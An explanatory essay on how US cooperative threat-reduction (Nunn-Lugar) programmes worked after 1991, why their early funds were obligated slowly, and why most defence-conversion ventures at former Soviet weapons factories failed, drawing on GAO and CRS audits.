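# Implementation failures in cooperative threat-reduction programmes

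## What was cooperative threat reduction, and how did it work?

Cooperative threat reduction (CTR) is the common name for US programmes that help other countries secure, destroy or convert weapons of mass destruction. Congress started them in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The first recipients were Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the four successor states with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The Department of Defense ran the original programme and began calling it the CTR programme in 1993; the Departments of Energy and State later ran related programmes. The whole effort is also called Nunn-Lugar, after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who proposed it.

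### The law of 1991 and its aims

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, nobody could be sure who would guard the thousands of nuclear weapons held at hundreds of bases and depots across four republics. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, written by Amy Woolf for members of Congress in 2012, describes the Senate debate over American assistance. Supporters feared that the weapons would stay divided among unstable new states, that someone would steal or sell them, and that parts would leak abroad. Opponents called the plan foreign aid and wanted the money for American forces. Some argued that if Washington paid to scrap old missiles, Moscow could spend what it saved on new ones. Senator Joseph Biden replied that Americans would be "assisting ourselves". The Senate voted 86 to 8 in favour, but members of Congress kept arguing for years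 over whether the programme was aid or defence.

Nunn and Lugar attached their plan to a bill about giving surplus tanks and artillery to NATO allies. Title II of the resulting *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* let the President set up a programme to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons; to transport, store, disable and safeguard weapons in connection with their destruction; and to establish verifiable safeguards against their spread. Congress seems to have expected a short emergency. It allowed up to $400 million, all from the fiscal year 1992 defence budget, and asked for quarterly reports for two years. It told the President to encourage recipients to pay the money back in oil, minerals or industrial goods, and barred aid for destroying weapons unless he certified that the recipient state was committed to six things, including arms control agreements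 and human rights.

Congress soon added other aims to the original three, which it told the Defense Department to treat as priorities. The largest addition was defence conversion, which meant moving weapons factories, laboratories and their staff to civilian production. The list in the U.S. Code's *22 USC 5952* also came to include cleaning up former bases and housing demobilised officers. Housing was relevant to disarmament because Ukrainian law entitled demobilised officers to a home, and officials in Kyiv warned that a shortage of flats could slow the dismantling of missiles. The Congress that sat from 1995 nevertheless banned CTR spending on both housing and clean-up.

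From the start, the programme stayed out of dismantling warheads. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found almost no evidence that American money was being used for that work. Defense officials told the auditors that Russia neither needed nor wanted a direct American role in it, according to GAO's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993). The programme instead paid for safer railcars and storage containers, and then increasingly for destroying the missiles, silos, submarines and bombers used to deliver warheads.

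### The legal chain

American officials could not spend money in a recipient state until the two governments had signed an umbrella agreement setting the legal terms for every project there. Russia signed on 17 June 1992. Much of the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) (SSD stands for "safe, secure, dismantlement") deals with risks that could ruin a contractor, such as lawsuits after an accident while draining rocket fuel. Russia agreed to bring no claims against the United States or its contractors for damage to Russian property or injury to Russian personnel, and to take responsibility for claims by third parties. It exempted the work from taxes and customs duties, and promised to use the goods only for their stated purpose and not to transfer them without American consent.

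Russia took on most of the firm obligations, while Article VIII made everything on the American side "subject to availability of appropriated funds". When the two governments later renewed the agreement until 2013, the Arms Control Association reported that Russian officials had complained for several years that its terms favoured Washington.

American officials also gained the right to examine how recipients used the aid, "if possible" where it was located, under procedures that the parties would agree on later. Agreement was slow because Russia, and then Ukraine, objected to the procedures, and Defense Department teams did not complete their first examinations until 1995.

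Each implementing agreement under an umbrella agreement covers one kind of project, describes the activities and their sequence, and caps what the United States will provide. One that Ukraine signed in March 1994, for instance, allowed up to $40 million for defence conversion. By June 1995 the Defense Department had projects under 38 implementing agreements, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Other departments also worked under the umbrella agreements. A separate US-Russian agreement on protecting nuclear material, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), places all its activities under the 1992 terms. Sharing an umbrella agreement was convenient, but a dispute over it could put many unrelated projects in doubt.

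Each government then named an executive agent, the ministry or agency that would carry out the agreements. The United States named the Defense Department. For nuclear weapons, Russia named its Ministry of Atomic Energy, which was separate from the Ministry of Defence and did not always share its interests. For example, the atomic ministry wanted a new store for nuclear material and had argued against using the defence ministry's existing ones.

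The last step was contracting. The United States usually gave recipient states goods and services rather than cash, and Congress had asked that the work use American technology and technicians as far as feasible. The Defense Department therefore bought cranes, incinerators and engineering advice, mostly through American firms. Bechtel National, for example, won the contract to plan the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons. On large projects, the department hired an "integrating contractor" to manage all phases and deal with the other firms. Providing goods makes it harder for a ministry to divert money, but officials on both sides must first agree on each item, and someone must then specify, order and ship it.

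Many American agencies took part in the programme. A steering group under the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, set priorities among proposals from several agencies. Its members came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The Defense Nuclear Agency ran the programme day to day, the Army Corps of Engineers worked on the design of Russia's storage facility for nuclear material, and another Army agency opened a chemical weapons office in Moscow. From fiscal year 1996, the Defense Department transferred nine projects to other departments. The State Department took over the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which pays former weapons scientists for civilian research, and shared the work on export controls with the Commerce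 Department. The Energy Department took over the projects to improve the guarding and counting of nuclear material.

### The money chain

Money for the programme had to go through several steps in Washington before it reached a contractor. Congress first passes an authorisation, a law that permits the activity and usually sets a ceiling on funding. This law doesn't provide the money, which Congress normally grants in a second law, called an appropriation.

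Congress funded the programme in fiscal years 1992 and 1993 through transfer authority, which let the Defense Department use money it already had for other purposes. The department therefore had to take the money from its other activities, but Congress barred it from taking anything essential to military readiness, including training and depot maintenance. The authority also expired after two years, and GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) records that the department lost more than half of its 1992 authority that way. Congress removed this obstacle by appropriating new money for the programme from fiscal year 1994.

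The executive branch must next notify Congress, at least 15 days before it commits funds to a project. The short wait is less of an obstacle than the notice itself, which must state the amount, the account it comes from and the activities it will pay for. Those details are hard to provide while the two governments are still arguing over what the project is.

An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract or an order. The recipient state can halt the process at this stage by not answering letters. In 1994, for example, Ukraine had not replied to the dates the United States proposed for technical meetings on emergency-response equipment, and the department could not buy any without a list of requirements. American firms can also hold up the process, as when a losing bidder's protest delayed a contract to dispose of Russian rocket fuel.

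Disbursement is the payment itself, which the department makes after the contractor has done work, sometimes long after. When GAO asked for the value of work done on 18 projects as of March 1995, the total was almost double what the department had recorded as paid. Low disbursement is therefore weak evidence that a project is idle. Public totals, by contrast, overstate what has been paid. Woolf warns in a footnote that the billions she describes as "spent" are appropriations, and that contractors have received less.

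The railcar project shows how much time can pass between the steps. The department first tried to adapt surplus American railcars for carrying warheads on Russian railways. This proved difficult, and engineers spent two years developing kits to improve Russia's own cars instead. Russian officials asked for kits for 115 cars but rejected the fire-suppression equipment because it was too heavy. At the end of 1992 the department had proposed to spend $20 million and had obligated about $3 million. By June 1994 it had obligated the full $21.5 million and paid out $14 million. American officials finished checking how Russia was using the kits in May 1995. The obligation figures alone could therefore mislead, making the project look like a failure in 1992 and suggesting in 1994 that all the equipment was in service.

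### Four kinds of failure

Critics of the programme often treat very different outcomes as the same. A project is delayed if it achieves its purpose, or still can, but later than planned. The harm depends on what happens in the meantime. Late cranes at a silo that nobody intends to use again cost money, but plutonium remains exposed until its store has locks.

A different kind of loss occurs when contractors finish a plant, or most of it, and it is never used for the work Congress paid for. Good construction management can't prevent this, because the cause is either a problem with what the plant was supposed to process or an owner who no longer wants it.

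Some projects deliver goods that people use but have no measurable effect on weapons. GAO looked for "specific material impact", meaning actual use of the aid toward the programme's aims. The Defense Department pointed to about 630 strategic launchers and bombers eliminated since the Soviet collapse. GAO replied that Russia had disposed of more than 400 of them before any American dismantling equipment arrived. The Defense and State Departments objected that GAO was ignoring the aid's political effect, above all in persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up nuclear weapons. GAO did not deny that effect, but it had set out to measure material impact. Both sides have a point, and a project with no measurable effect may still have had some effect. In 2000, for example, GAO told Congress that nobody may ever know how far grants to weapons scientists reduced their temptation to sell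 their skills.

Loss of access means that American personnel cannot enter a site or can no longer legally work there. The Defense Department bought and tested security equipment for Russian warhead stores but could not install it, because the Russian defence ministry kept Americans out of the buildings until the two sides reached agreements in 2003. Access can also end for a whole country at once. Under the 1992 text of the umbrella agreement, Russia's promises on liability and taxes continued after the agreement ended, but its promise to ease the entry and exit of American staff did not. The agreement expired in June 2013, and Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* describes its replacement as "pared-down". By 2015 cooperation with Russia had nearly stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

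### What the evidence can bear

Most of the detailed evidence comes from GAO. Its reports give dated figures for each project, and many print the departments' objections in full. But members of Congress commission these audits, often because they suspect a problem, and auditors look for faults. A project that finishes without trouble may get one line. Timing adds to the bias, because the best-known audits date from 1993 to 1995, when much of the equipment had yet to arrive and auditors could not yet tell a late project from one that would never work.

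The figures are also less reliable than they look. GAO assembled its 1994 spending data from several Defense Department offices, and it says it did not verify the data agencies supplied for *Former Soviet Union*, its wider survey of American aid. The department's own records were poor. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* of September 1995, the department's required report on whether aid was being used as intended was dated 5 January 1995 but came out on 31 May, and its lists of deliveries were outdated and inaccurate.

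Russian records are even scarcer. GAO's only source for the pace of warhead dismantlement was Russian officials, who gave a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 a year. By July 1995 Defense Department teams had carried out only five on-site audits, in three countries. GAO's staff visited some projects and interviewed Russian and Ukrainian officials, but they wrote for Congress and got most of their documents from American agencies. Audits that attribute a stoppage to "Russian delays" usually don't include the Russian ministry's explanation.

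## Why did the first money take years to be spent?

By the end of 1992, a year after Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law, the Defense Department had obligated $20.4 million, while the 22 projects it was proposing would cost $303.5 million. Nearly all of the obligated money was for Russia, with a little for general support costs, and GAO found no obligations for Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. The gap had widened by June 1994. GAO reported in its October 1994 audit that the department planned to spend $969 million on 36 projects, but by June had obligated only $223 million and paid out about $50 million.

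For most of the period, the programme had very little money of its own, although these figures make it look as if it had far more than it could use.

### Permission to move money

The transfer authority for fiscal years 1992 and 1993 covered up to $400 million a year, all of which had to come from budgets that other parts of the Pentagon were relying on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wanted Congress to end the programme, said the first $400 million came from the department's operations and maintenance accounts, which pay for fuel, spare parts, training and repairs. Training and depot maintenance were off limits, so officials had to look for other money the armed services could spare.

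Programme officials at first found the money in the Defense Business Operations Fund, a revolving fund through which the military services bought supplies and repairs. By 1993, money from that fund was no longer available, according to the Defense Department's Comptroller's Office. Programme officials told GAO that they then had difficulty finding sources inside the department for fiscal year 1993 projects worth $310 million. This is unsurprising, since an office that gave up money for the programme got nothing in return.

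Congress had already extended the programme's 1992 authority to transfer funds once, but officials still failed to transfer $212 million within the two years allowed, and they lost access to it at the end of fiscal year 1993. They blamed late agreements and changing project requirements. The money had never left the accounts it was supposed to come from, but the programme no longer had permission to take it, and officials soon asked Congress to restore that permission.

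GAO concluded that the programme had only $278 million available to spend in March 1994. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which helped to set the programme's priorities, held that $988 million had been available and that $278 million was just the part officials had not yet committed to projects. GAO's reading fits the other numbers better. Two years of authority came to $800 million, and subtracting the $212 million that lapsed and the $310 million without a ready source leaves exactly $278 million.

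The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, updated in 2003, puts the total lapsed authority at $329 million by the end of 1994. That suggests that about $117 million of the 1993 authority also lapsed.

### Ukraine's missiles

The largest project in the 1994 audit was eliminating strategic nuclear arms in Ukraine. Ukraine had 176 missiles and silos to dismantle and lacked the equipment to do it, and American officials planned to pay more than 70 percent of the estimated cost. They set aside $185 million. By mid-June 1994 they had obligated $4.67 million of this, or 2.5 percent, and had paid out $30,000.

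Most of the delay came from waiting for agreements to be signed. Ukraine did not sign its umbrella agreement until October 1993. It also took nearly a year longer than planned to sign the implementing agreement on dismantling missiles and launchers, which held up the first $135 million. The department could not place the main orders until Ukraine signed. It then awarded contracts for cranes, bulldozers and graders, and hired a Ukrainian company to design a plant for draining fuel from missiles. Design contracts are small compared with construction contracts, so the obligated sum was bound to stay low for a while even after the agreement.

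The $30,000 figure is misleading. At Ukraine's emergency request, the department had delivered cranes, all-terrain vehicles, communications equipment, truck batteries, power saws, petrol and diesel, which Ukraine used to help send nuclear warheads back to Russia. GAO listed these deliveries and the $30,000 payment in the same audit but did not reconcile them. The discrepancy most likely reflects the usual lag between a delivery and the department's record of paying for it.

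Once the contracts were in place, the money moved quickly. GAO reported that the department had obligated $90 million for the project by May 1995, about nineteen times as much as eleven months earlier, and that contractors had done work worth more than $52 million by that March. Payment took much longer. By May 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had notified Congress of $702 million for all its projects in Ukraine, obligated $635 million and paid $585 million.

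### Late agreements

The date of the agreement also mattered outside Ukraine. The table lists the date of each umbrella agreement, as given by the Congressional Research Service, and the spending that GAO recorded in June 1994.

| Recipient state | Umbrella agreement | Planned | Obligated by June 1994 | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | June 1992 | $484 million | $188 million | 39% |
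| Belarus | October 1992 | $75 million | $15 million | 20% |
| Ukraine | October 1993 | $273 million | $12 million | 4% |
| Kazakhstan | December 1993 | $100 million | $2 million | 2% |

The earlier a country signed, the larger the share of its money the department had obligated. With only four countries, this pattern could be partly coincidence, and Russia's first projects included simple goods such as armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit. But the differences are large. In Kazakhstan, where the department planned to spend $70 million to destroy missile silos, it had obligated $120,000.

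Some of these delays came from Washington. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts believe the administration of George H. W. Bush thought the programme premature and would rather have spent the money on American forces. The administration sent negotiating teams to Moscow but did little to identify specific projects until Congress grew impatient. The negotiators also faced new governments in which it was often unclear who was responsible for what. Many of the officials they found were suspicious of the offer, and some Russians would not open sensitive nuclear sites unless they could visit American ones.

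Spending was sometimes delayed even after an agreement was signed. The Russian parliament held up the agreement on the Moscow science centre for almost two years. At the end of 1992 the department had obligated $150,000 of the $25 million it planned to give the centre. The centre opened in March 1994, and by June the department had obligated $23 million. By May 1995 it had paid the centre $20.9 million, but the centre had paid out only $2.8 million in salaries and project costs. The payment records therefore ran well ahead of the work, unlike those in Ukraine, which had lagged behind it.

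### Projects that were not ready

Late umbrella agreements don't fully explain the delay, because Russian projects moved at different speeds after June 1992. By June 1994 the department had obligated all the money planned for railcar kits and $48 million of the $50 million planned for containers to hold nuclear material. It had obligated only $28 million of the $130 million planned for eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines, $250,000 of the $30 million for controlling and accounting for nuclear material, and none of the $30 million for a chemical weapons laboratory.

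In the fast projects, both sides had described the product well enough for someone to order it. Russia took more than a year to choose a location for the laboratory. The atomic ministry at first restricted the work on nuclear material to materials that posed little risk of being made into weapons, and American officials also had trouble buying equipment. Russia was slow to specify the equipment it wanted for the planned store of material from dismantled warheads, and the department had obligated only $15 million of the $75 million set aside for it.

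The department also chose to leave some of the money for the store unspent. Defense officials told GAO that they would not provide the $75 million of equipment until Russia had named the site, obtained local permits and broken ground. They were also prepared to end their support if Russia did not put its own money into the project. Low spending can therefore reflect a donor sensibly protecting its money until a partner commits.

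American rules and mistakes added to the delay. For several years the department used its standard procedures to request proposals and award contracts. It set up a separate programme office in 1994, partly to speed this up. The project to supply containers for nuclear material ran late even though nearly all its money had been obligated. One container failed a test in December 1994, and an independent analysis found both technical and managerial deficiencies. The department had meant to start shipping 1,000 containers a month in March 1995. In June it was still waiting to decide on full production, and Russian officials were complaining to GAO's auditors about the delay.

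### Budgeting without a plan

The programme had no multiyear plan for its first three years, although a rough outline existed from the beginning. The Cato Institute recounts that in January 1992 Ashton Carter, a Harvard academic who had helped to create the programme, set out five stages for dealing with Soviet warheads. The two sides would count and tag the warheads, move them to perhaps 25 sites, dismantle them, store the material and then clean up the nuclear facilities. Russia refused American involvement in the dismantling, and nobody turned the other stages into a budget. When GAO asked in the winter of 1992–93 for a single ranked list of everything that affected the destruction of the weapons, officials did not have one.

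The steering group in Washington chose among proposals as agencies and Soviet experts put them forward. When the Defense Department first requested money for the programme in its own budget, for fiscal year 1994, it did not tell Congress which projects the money would pay for. Officials had not worked out what the whole job would cost, and they told GAO that they would keep asking for $400 million a year because they believed Congress had accepted that level.

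It is less clear how much the lack of a plan slowed spending. Programme officials did not mention it when they explained the delays to GAO, and no plan could have made Ukraine sign sooner. But a two-year limit makes planning more valuable. With a ranked list of projects and realistic dates, officials would have seen by early 1993 that several projects could not use the 1992 authority in time, and they would have had some months to move it to projects that could. They might still have lacked a source for the money.

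The Defense Department agreed that it needed a long-term process and promised one new office to set policy and another to manage purchasing. GAO replied that the department had not said when it would set them up or how they would work together. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the heading "Lack of CTR Planning" was "needlessly pejorative". It also argued that the National Security Council should do the planning, since several agencies shared the programme. GAO kept its recommendation to the Defense Department because the department held the spending authority.

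### New money and the first plan

Direct appropriations replaced transfer authority from fiscal year 1994. They were at first also $400 million a year, but the programme could not spend any of this money until some time after March 1994. In May 1994 the department set up a programme office under its acquisition chief, which drafted the first multiyear plan on orders from Congress. Officials were to revise this classified plan every year and use it to guide the programme until its expected end in 2001.

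Obligations were already rising fast, from about $117 million on 12 April 1994 to $222 million on 31 May, while disbursements stayed at around $44 million. According to GAO, the department had obligated $599 million and paid $177 million by 8 May 1995. Officials had predicted in 1994 that obligations would reach almost $600 million by the end of fiscal year 1995. Obligations reached that level nearly five months early, and officials now expected them to pass $800 million by the end of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department had obligated over $3.5 billion and spent nearly $2.9 billion by May 2003, although the figures in the Service's own country table add up to about $200 million less in each case.

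The whole change cannot be attributed to the new appropriations, because too much else happened at about the same time. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had signed their umbrella agreements in late 1993, the Russian science centre opened in March 1994, and the Clinton administration was more committed to the programme than its predecessor had been. The multiyear plan probably contributed least, since the programme office that wrote it did not exist until May 1994, after the rise had started.

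Direct funding also let Congress and the department move money away from projects that could not use it. In 1995 a Defense official told GAO that $10 million meant for a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons would go to other uses. The department requested $104 million for the following year for work on Russian chemical weapons, including this plant. But the two countries had not finished evaluating the technology Russia wanted to use there, and an official said he could realistically expect to obligate only $50 million to $70 million. GAO suggested that Congress cut about $34 million from the request and hold back any other money for designing or building the plant until the evaluation was complete.

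The Defense Department objected that the two sides had already agreed on a technology and that it needed the $34.3 million for the first payment to the main contractor. GAO answered that Russia had picked an unproven method, which the United States would not have recommended and was now trying to validate. GAO also said that in mid-May the department had assigned $34.3 million to further technology development, some of it still undefined, and had produced too little paperwork to justify the change. GAO had the stronger case on this point, since the department's own official doubted that he could use the full amount.

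For fiscal year 1996, Congress approved $300 million of the $371 million the administration had requested for the programme. It also gave $33 million to the State Department and $70 million to the Energy Department to continue projects begun under the programme. In fiscal year 2003, Congress took $83.6 million out of the request for the chemical plant and allowed the administration to spend it on storing and eliminating nuclear weapons. Later disputes over the conditions Congress set also held up money, but they had little to do with the delays of 1992 to 1995.

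### The charge of waste

The slow start led some in Congress to worry that the money was going on flights and hotels for delegations to Moscow. GAO found that 185 officials and laboratory staff made 343 trips to the former Soviet states between December 1991 and December 1992, which cost about $1.7 million. Only about $360,000 of this came from money transferred to the programme, and the agencies paid the rest from their ordinary budgets. GAO did not judge whether the amount of travel was appropriate, but the Defense and State Departments said it was. One group of 62 people went to Russia and Ukraine for meetings in May and June 1992, and according to the State Department these led to four agreements that the two presidents signed that June. Since no project could start without an agreement, the trips appear to have been some of the more useful spending of that year.

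In the mid-1990s, the Cato Institute argued more broadly that the urgent need had passed, that an emergency effort had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy, and that the programme had done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It said the lack of results might be a blessing, because the programme "has not had the opportunity to waste much money". It also argued that American aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems, freeing money for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons.

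These complaints are hard to reconcile. By June 1994 the department had paid out $46 million on all its Russian projects, too little to have freed much money for the Russian army. The objection is stronger as a warning about later years, when the sums were much larger, but even then it depends on whether Russia would have done the work without help.

Defense officials accepted GAO's account of why spending was slow but disagreed with GAO about what the slow spending meant. William Perry, Secretary of Defense from 1994, called the programme "defense by other means", and the administration argued that helping to deactivate nuclear weapons cost far less than maintaining forces to deter them. The State Department, which credited the mere promise of aid with political results, complained that GAO tended to "equate expenditure of funds with success". GAO denied this and said it had only explained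 why officials had not spent the funds sooner. However, the programme could not have relied on promises for many more years, because a promise works only as long as the other side expects delivery.

### Money, usable money or ready projects

In 1992 the programme had enough money on paper but too few projects ready to receive it. Congress allowed $400 million a year from the start, and by the end of 1992 the department had obligated about 5 percent of the first year's sum. It still had access to the Defense Business Operations Fund and nearly a year left on the 1992 authority. Its umbrella agreement with Belarus dated only from October, and it had none with Ukraine or Kazakhstan.

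Usable money ran short in 1993, partly because of a shortage of projects. While officials waited for the agreements they needed before they could spend money, the 1992 authority lapsed and the easiest source of funds ran out. The lack of money could then delay new agreements, because, as the Defense Department told GAO, it could not offer a recipient state more aid and sign an amendment until Congress had authorised and appropriated the funds.

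Even so, usable money was probably not the tighter limit overall. In April 1994 the department had obligated $117 million of the $278 million available, and by June, after a rapid rise, obligations were still below $278 million. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some of the $278 million may have been reserved for stalled projects while other projects lacked funds.

The chemical weapons projects provide the best evidence, because they stayed slow after the funding problem had gone. The department had committed $55 million to them before 1995. By May 1995, direct appropriations were in their second year and a multiyear plan had finally been written, but GAO found that the department had obligated only $22.2 million and paid $7.3 million. American and Russian officials still disagreed about which munitions to destroy first and which technology to use, and Russia had been slow to provide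 information about its storage sites and to let Americans into them.

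## Why did so few weapons factories become civilian businesses?

The department had less trouble spending money on defence conversion than on chemical weapons. By March 1997 it had paid out $143 million of the $179.7 million it had told Congress it would spend on converting Soviet weapons factories to civilian work. Yet of the 24 projects covered in GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997), only four had started production and appeared to be moving forward.

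The department never expected to convert the whole industry with its own money. The Soviet Union left 2,000 to 4,000 defence enterprises with 9 million to 14 million workers, and one Russian estimate put the cost of conversion in Russia alone at $150 billion. In 1994 the department thought its own projects might eventually cost $250 million. It called this money "seed capital" and expected it to attract much larger private investment by showing that American companies could do business with former missile factories. Officials also told GAO that conversion would improve security, because factory managers with nothing else to make would want to keep their weapons lines open and export the output, and governments would hesitate to close plants if the workers had nowhere to go.

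GAO thought any effect of conversion on the spread of weapons was likely to be remote. Many Russian officials wanted to keep a large arms industry, partly to earn hard currency from exports. Three of the first four Russian enterprises the department picked were going to remain state-owned, and profits and technology from the new businesses could flow back to those enterprises. The department complained that GAO had listed the risks of conversion and left out the benefits, though it accepted that some ventures would fail.

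### How a project was set up

Congress authorised the conversion programme in late 1993. The department decided to concentrate on factories that had worked on weapons of mass destruction, although the law did not require this. It and several other agencies drew up a list of 150 enterprises in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The criteria were broad enough to include makers of warships and military communications equipment as well as makers of missiles and warheads.

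In a typical project, the department picked an enterprise, asked American companies for proposals and awarded one a contract. That company and the enterprise then formed a joint venture to make a civilian product. The company brought government money and often some of its own, while the enterprise provided buildings and workers.

The department could also invest through the Defense Enterprise Fund, a private non-profit company that it funded. The fund was incorporated in June 1994 with an initial grant of $7.7 million. It could make loans or buy shares in joint ventures, but had to tell the department if it chose an enterprise outside the list of 150. It approved its first investment in April 1995.

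The department chose its first partners faster than the 1994 audit suggests. GAO reported that by June of that year the department had issued only a draft request for proposals on four Russian enterprises and had obligated $150,000 of the $40 million it planned for conversion in Russia. The contract dates in the 1997 audit show that it awarded two of the four contracts that same month and the other two in July, about eight months after Congress passed the law. It had awarded its first two contracts in Belarus in April. Contracts in Kazakhstan did not follow until early 1995, and those for three of the Ukrainian enterprises not until October 1995.

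The table follows seven of the ventures from contract to production, using the dates that GAO recorded.

| Enterprise | New product | Contract | First production | Position in early 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belomo, Belarus | Laser pointers | April 1994 | Not recorded | Closed in 1996 |
| Integral, Belarus | Simple computer chips | April 1994 | May 1995 | Closed after the American partner left |
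| Hartron, Ukraine | Controls for nuclear power plants | May 1994 | First delivery May 1996 | Producing, but customers paid late |
| Mashinostroyenia, Russia | Bottled cola | June 1994 | Never | Cancelled in April 1996 |
| Istok, Russia | Hearing aids | July 1994 | Early summer 1995 | Producing, with few buyers |
| Gidromash, Kazakhstan | Cryogenic vessels | March 1995 | July 1996 | Growing |
| Orizon, Ukraine | Plastic windows and doors | October 1995 | March 1997 | Just starting |

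Where both dates are known, the ventures took between about eleven months and two years to go from contract to production. For the early ventures, this was longer than the department had taken to find a partner.

### The 1997 audit

Between July 1996 and March 1997, GAO reviewed 20 projects that the department managed and the first four investments by the Defense Enterprise Fund. The auditors examined records, interviewed officials and company managers, and visited 12 projects in Russia and Kazakhstan. For projects in Belarus and Ukraine, they relied on documents and statements from the department and its contractors.

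| Position in early 1997 | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| No longer operating | 5 |
| Not yet producing, with major obstacles | 4 |
| Not yet producing, with no apparent obstacles | 4 |
| Producing, with major obstacles | 3 |
| Producing and moving forward | 4 |
| Housing for demobilised officers | 4 |

The department had spent less than the full $143 million on factories. It had spent about $45 million on the housing projects and granted a total of $51.7 million to the Fund, which had invested only $16.6 million by December 1996. That leaves about $46 million for 16 contracts to set up civilian businesses.

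The ventures were also tiny compared with the enterprises that hosted them. A typical one occupied a single disused building in a large complex. The audit's employment figures for the 20 business projects add up to roughly 1,500 people, including those at ventures that had already closed. Several host enterprises each had more than 10,000 workers, many of them idle or unpaid. So even a thriving joint venture usually changed little about the weapons factory around it.

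The auditors could not confirm that any project had reduced the capacity to make weapons. To measure this, they would have needed to know how much each enterprise could produce at the start, and whether it had since modernised or moved production elsewhere. They found that at least 11 projects used buildings where people had once worked on weapons of mass destruction, and that at least eight employed people who had done such work. Only one project took over resources that were still making these weapons, and converting an abandoned building is unlikely to have reduced output much.

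### Laser pointers, cola and cryogenic vessels

The Belarusian company Belomo had employed 40,000 people at its peak, making optics for reconnaissance satellites and tanks. In April 1994 the department awarded a $960,000 contract for a joint venture there to make presentation laser pointers. The venture refurbished a workshop of 12,900 square feet, hired 88 former defence workers and produced 19,023 pointers, which works out at about $50 of contract money per pointer. Retail prices then fell, Asian suppliers entered the market, and the venture closed in 1996. The partners converted the workshop and retrained its staff, but they had picked a product that others could make more cheaply.

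At Mashinostroyenia, a Russian maker of cruise and intercontinental missiles, the department planned to turn a building that supplied nitrogen for missile production into a cola bottling plant under a $5.1 million contract. Managers told GAO that the department had chosen the project without consulting them, and that they did not want low-skilled work at a high-technology company. Mashinostroyenia and its American partner could not settle their differences, and the American company asked to leave. The department cancelled the contract in April 1996, nearly two years after awarding it, having spent only $195,000.

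Little money was at risk because the partners never reached the expensive stage. The Russian managers also said they had learned something about American business, and they later negotiated partnerships with other American companies. In February 1996, before the cola contract ended, the Fund approved $2 million for a venture that would employ Mashinostroyenia's military programmers to write commercial software. This was much closer to what the company was good at, but the Western partner withdrew from it too.

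The department's best result came at Gidromash in Kazakhstan. The factory had made submarine-launched missiles, and in 1994 about 40 percent of it was still producing anti-submarine rockets and missiles. Under a $3 million contract from March 1995, a joint venture began making cryogenic vessels, which hold very cold liquefied gases. The venture took over 699,700 square feet, more than fifty times the space used at Belomo, and reused some of the old machinery. Auditors heard that one large lathe for making missiles was rusting outside.

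Production began in July 1996. The venture employed 374 of the factory's former workers, had firm orders for 150 vessels and was selling in Europe. Its managers expected sales to rise from $5–6 million in 1996 to at least $20 million by 2000, but they had an interest in the venture and made the forecast only months after it opened. This was the only project in which a joint venture had converted an entire enterprise from active missile production.

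Gidromash had some advantages that would have been hard to reproduce. It had about 1,400 workers in 1994, far fewer than Belomo, so one venture could employ a large part of the workforce. Making missile casings also requires many of the skills needed to make pressure vessels. The contract offered less money per job than Belomo's, about $8,000 compared with $11,000, so the size of the subsidy doesn't explain the difference.

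### Why ventures failed

GAO did not review how the department or the Fund selected projects and partners, or evaluate how individual contracts were managed. It also accepted, without verifying, the department's statement that the 150 enterprises were connected to weapons of mass destruction. The audit therefore can't show whether the department chose badly, although its project histories help separate the possible causes.

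Slow selection explains little of the failure. The department awarded contracts for the first seven business projects in Belarus and Russia between April and September 1994. By early 1997, four had closed or been cancelled, and the other three faced major obstacles. The four Kazakh projects started later, and two were in production and making progress. With so few projects, differences between the countries could explain this pattern, but the pattern does not suggest that an earlier start would have saved the first group. At Mashinostroyenia, the department might have done better to spend longer choosing and to ask the managers what they wanted to make.

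Weak demand was a bigger problem. The hearing-aid venture at Istok could make 250,000 devices a year and planned to sell them to a Russian government agency that supplied more than 200 clinics. The agency ran short of money and bought aids only for people with severe hearing loss, and Istok's model was unsuitable for them. The venture made about 25,000 devices and had no other product to sell. Another Russian company built prototypes for an air traffic control system, but the government had not invited bids for one. In Ukraine, a joint venture built 261 prefabricated homes for demobilised officers, then found no other customers.

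Several of these businesses relied on sales to governments or state companies that had no money. Three of the four ventures that were making progress targeted foreign markets. Gidromash sold vessels in Europe, a factory in St Petersburg made excavator frames for a plant in Belgium, and a Kazakh venture planned to sell circuit boards worldwide through its American partner. Foreign customers could usually pay, though selling abroad did not protect a business from cheaper competitors, as Belomo found.

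Department officials said that the Russian projects faced the same difficulties as any other investment in Russia. That is probably true, but it weakens the case for the projects as demonstrations, because a failed joint venture at a missile factory would be unlikely to persuade other companies to try one.

Some ventures could not raise enough capital. The American partner in a Ukrainian mobile-phone project did not have the money to continue. In Russia, a venture that refurbished dental chairs needed at least $250,000 more to start bottling disinfectant, which it expected to be its most profitable business. Its managers had underestimated the cost of equipment and building work, and Russian customs and the American equipment maker had delayed the project by more than a year. Poor sales and lack of capital often went together. Istok, for example, needed new money largely because its first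 product had not sold.

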